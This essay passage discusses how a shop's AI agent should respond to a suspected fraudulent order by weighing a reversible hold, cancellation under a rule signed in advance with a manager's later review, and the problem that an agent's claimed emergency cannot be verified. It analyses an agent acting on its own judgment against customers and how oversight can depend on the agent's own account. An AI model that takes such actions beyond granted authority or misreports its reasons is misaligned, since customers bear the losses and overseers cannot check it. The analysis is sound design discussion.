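**A reversible holding step**, such as keeping the parcel back until morning, needs much less evidence. If a thief placed the order, this saves $900, and if the customer did, the delay costs her perhaps $10. Holding the parcel is therefore worthwhile if the probability of theft is above 10/910, or about 1%. Reversibility also seems to matter to users. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, suggests that they want to confirm actions that are irreversible or visible to others, but that high stakes alone don't make them want to.

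But a 1% threshold means that nearly all the parcels held at that level of suspicion belong to honest customers. Some of these customers will lose much more than $10, for example if the parcel contains a wheelchair part. A hold can also become permanent if nobody reviews it, so the shop should set a time when each hold ends unless a person renews it, and tell the customer how to object. In some emergencies, no holding step is available because the delay itself causes the harm.

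**Acting under a rule agreed beforehand** is the remaining choice. The shop might sign a grant that lets the agent cancel any order over $500 to a new address between midnight and 06:00, if it records its reasons before acting and a manager reviews them by 09:00. The shop can weigh the losses calmly in advance, and the agent doesn't have to claim authority for itself. Models also seem good at following clear rules. Three models that Pochampally tested applied written rules with 97 to 100% accuracy, although the cases were invented and involved routine shop decisions, not emergencies.

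Such rules may not cover an emergency, because emergencies are often situations nobody planned for. A review at 09:00 also comes too late to help a customer who needed her order before then, and a manager who already knows the outcome may credit or blame the agent for luck. The review is most useful when the rule depends on facts that another system records, such as the time, the price and the address. If the rule instead applies whenever the agent "reasonably suspects fraud", the manager may have only the agent's own account to go on.

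The shop can combine these choices by having the agent hold the parcel, message the customer at once, and cancel the order only if the signed rule allows it. If there is no rule and no safe way to wait, a relying party can't tell whether an agent's claim of an emergency is true. Refusing will then sometimes be wrong, and the people who write the grants should know in advance who will bear the loss.
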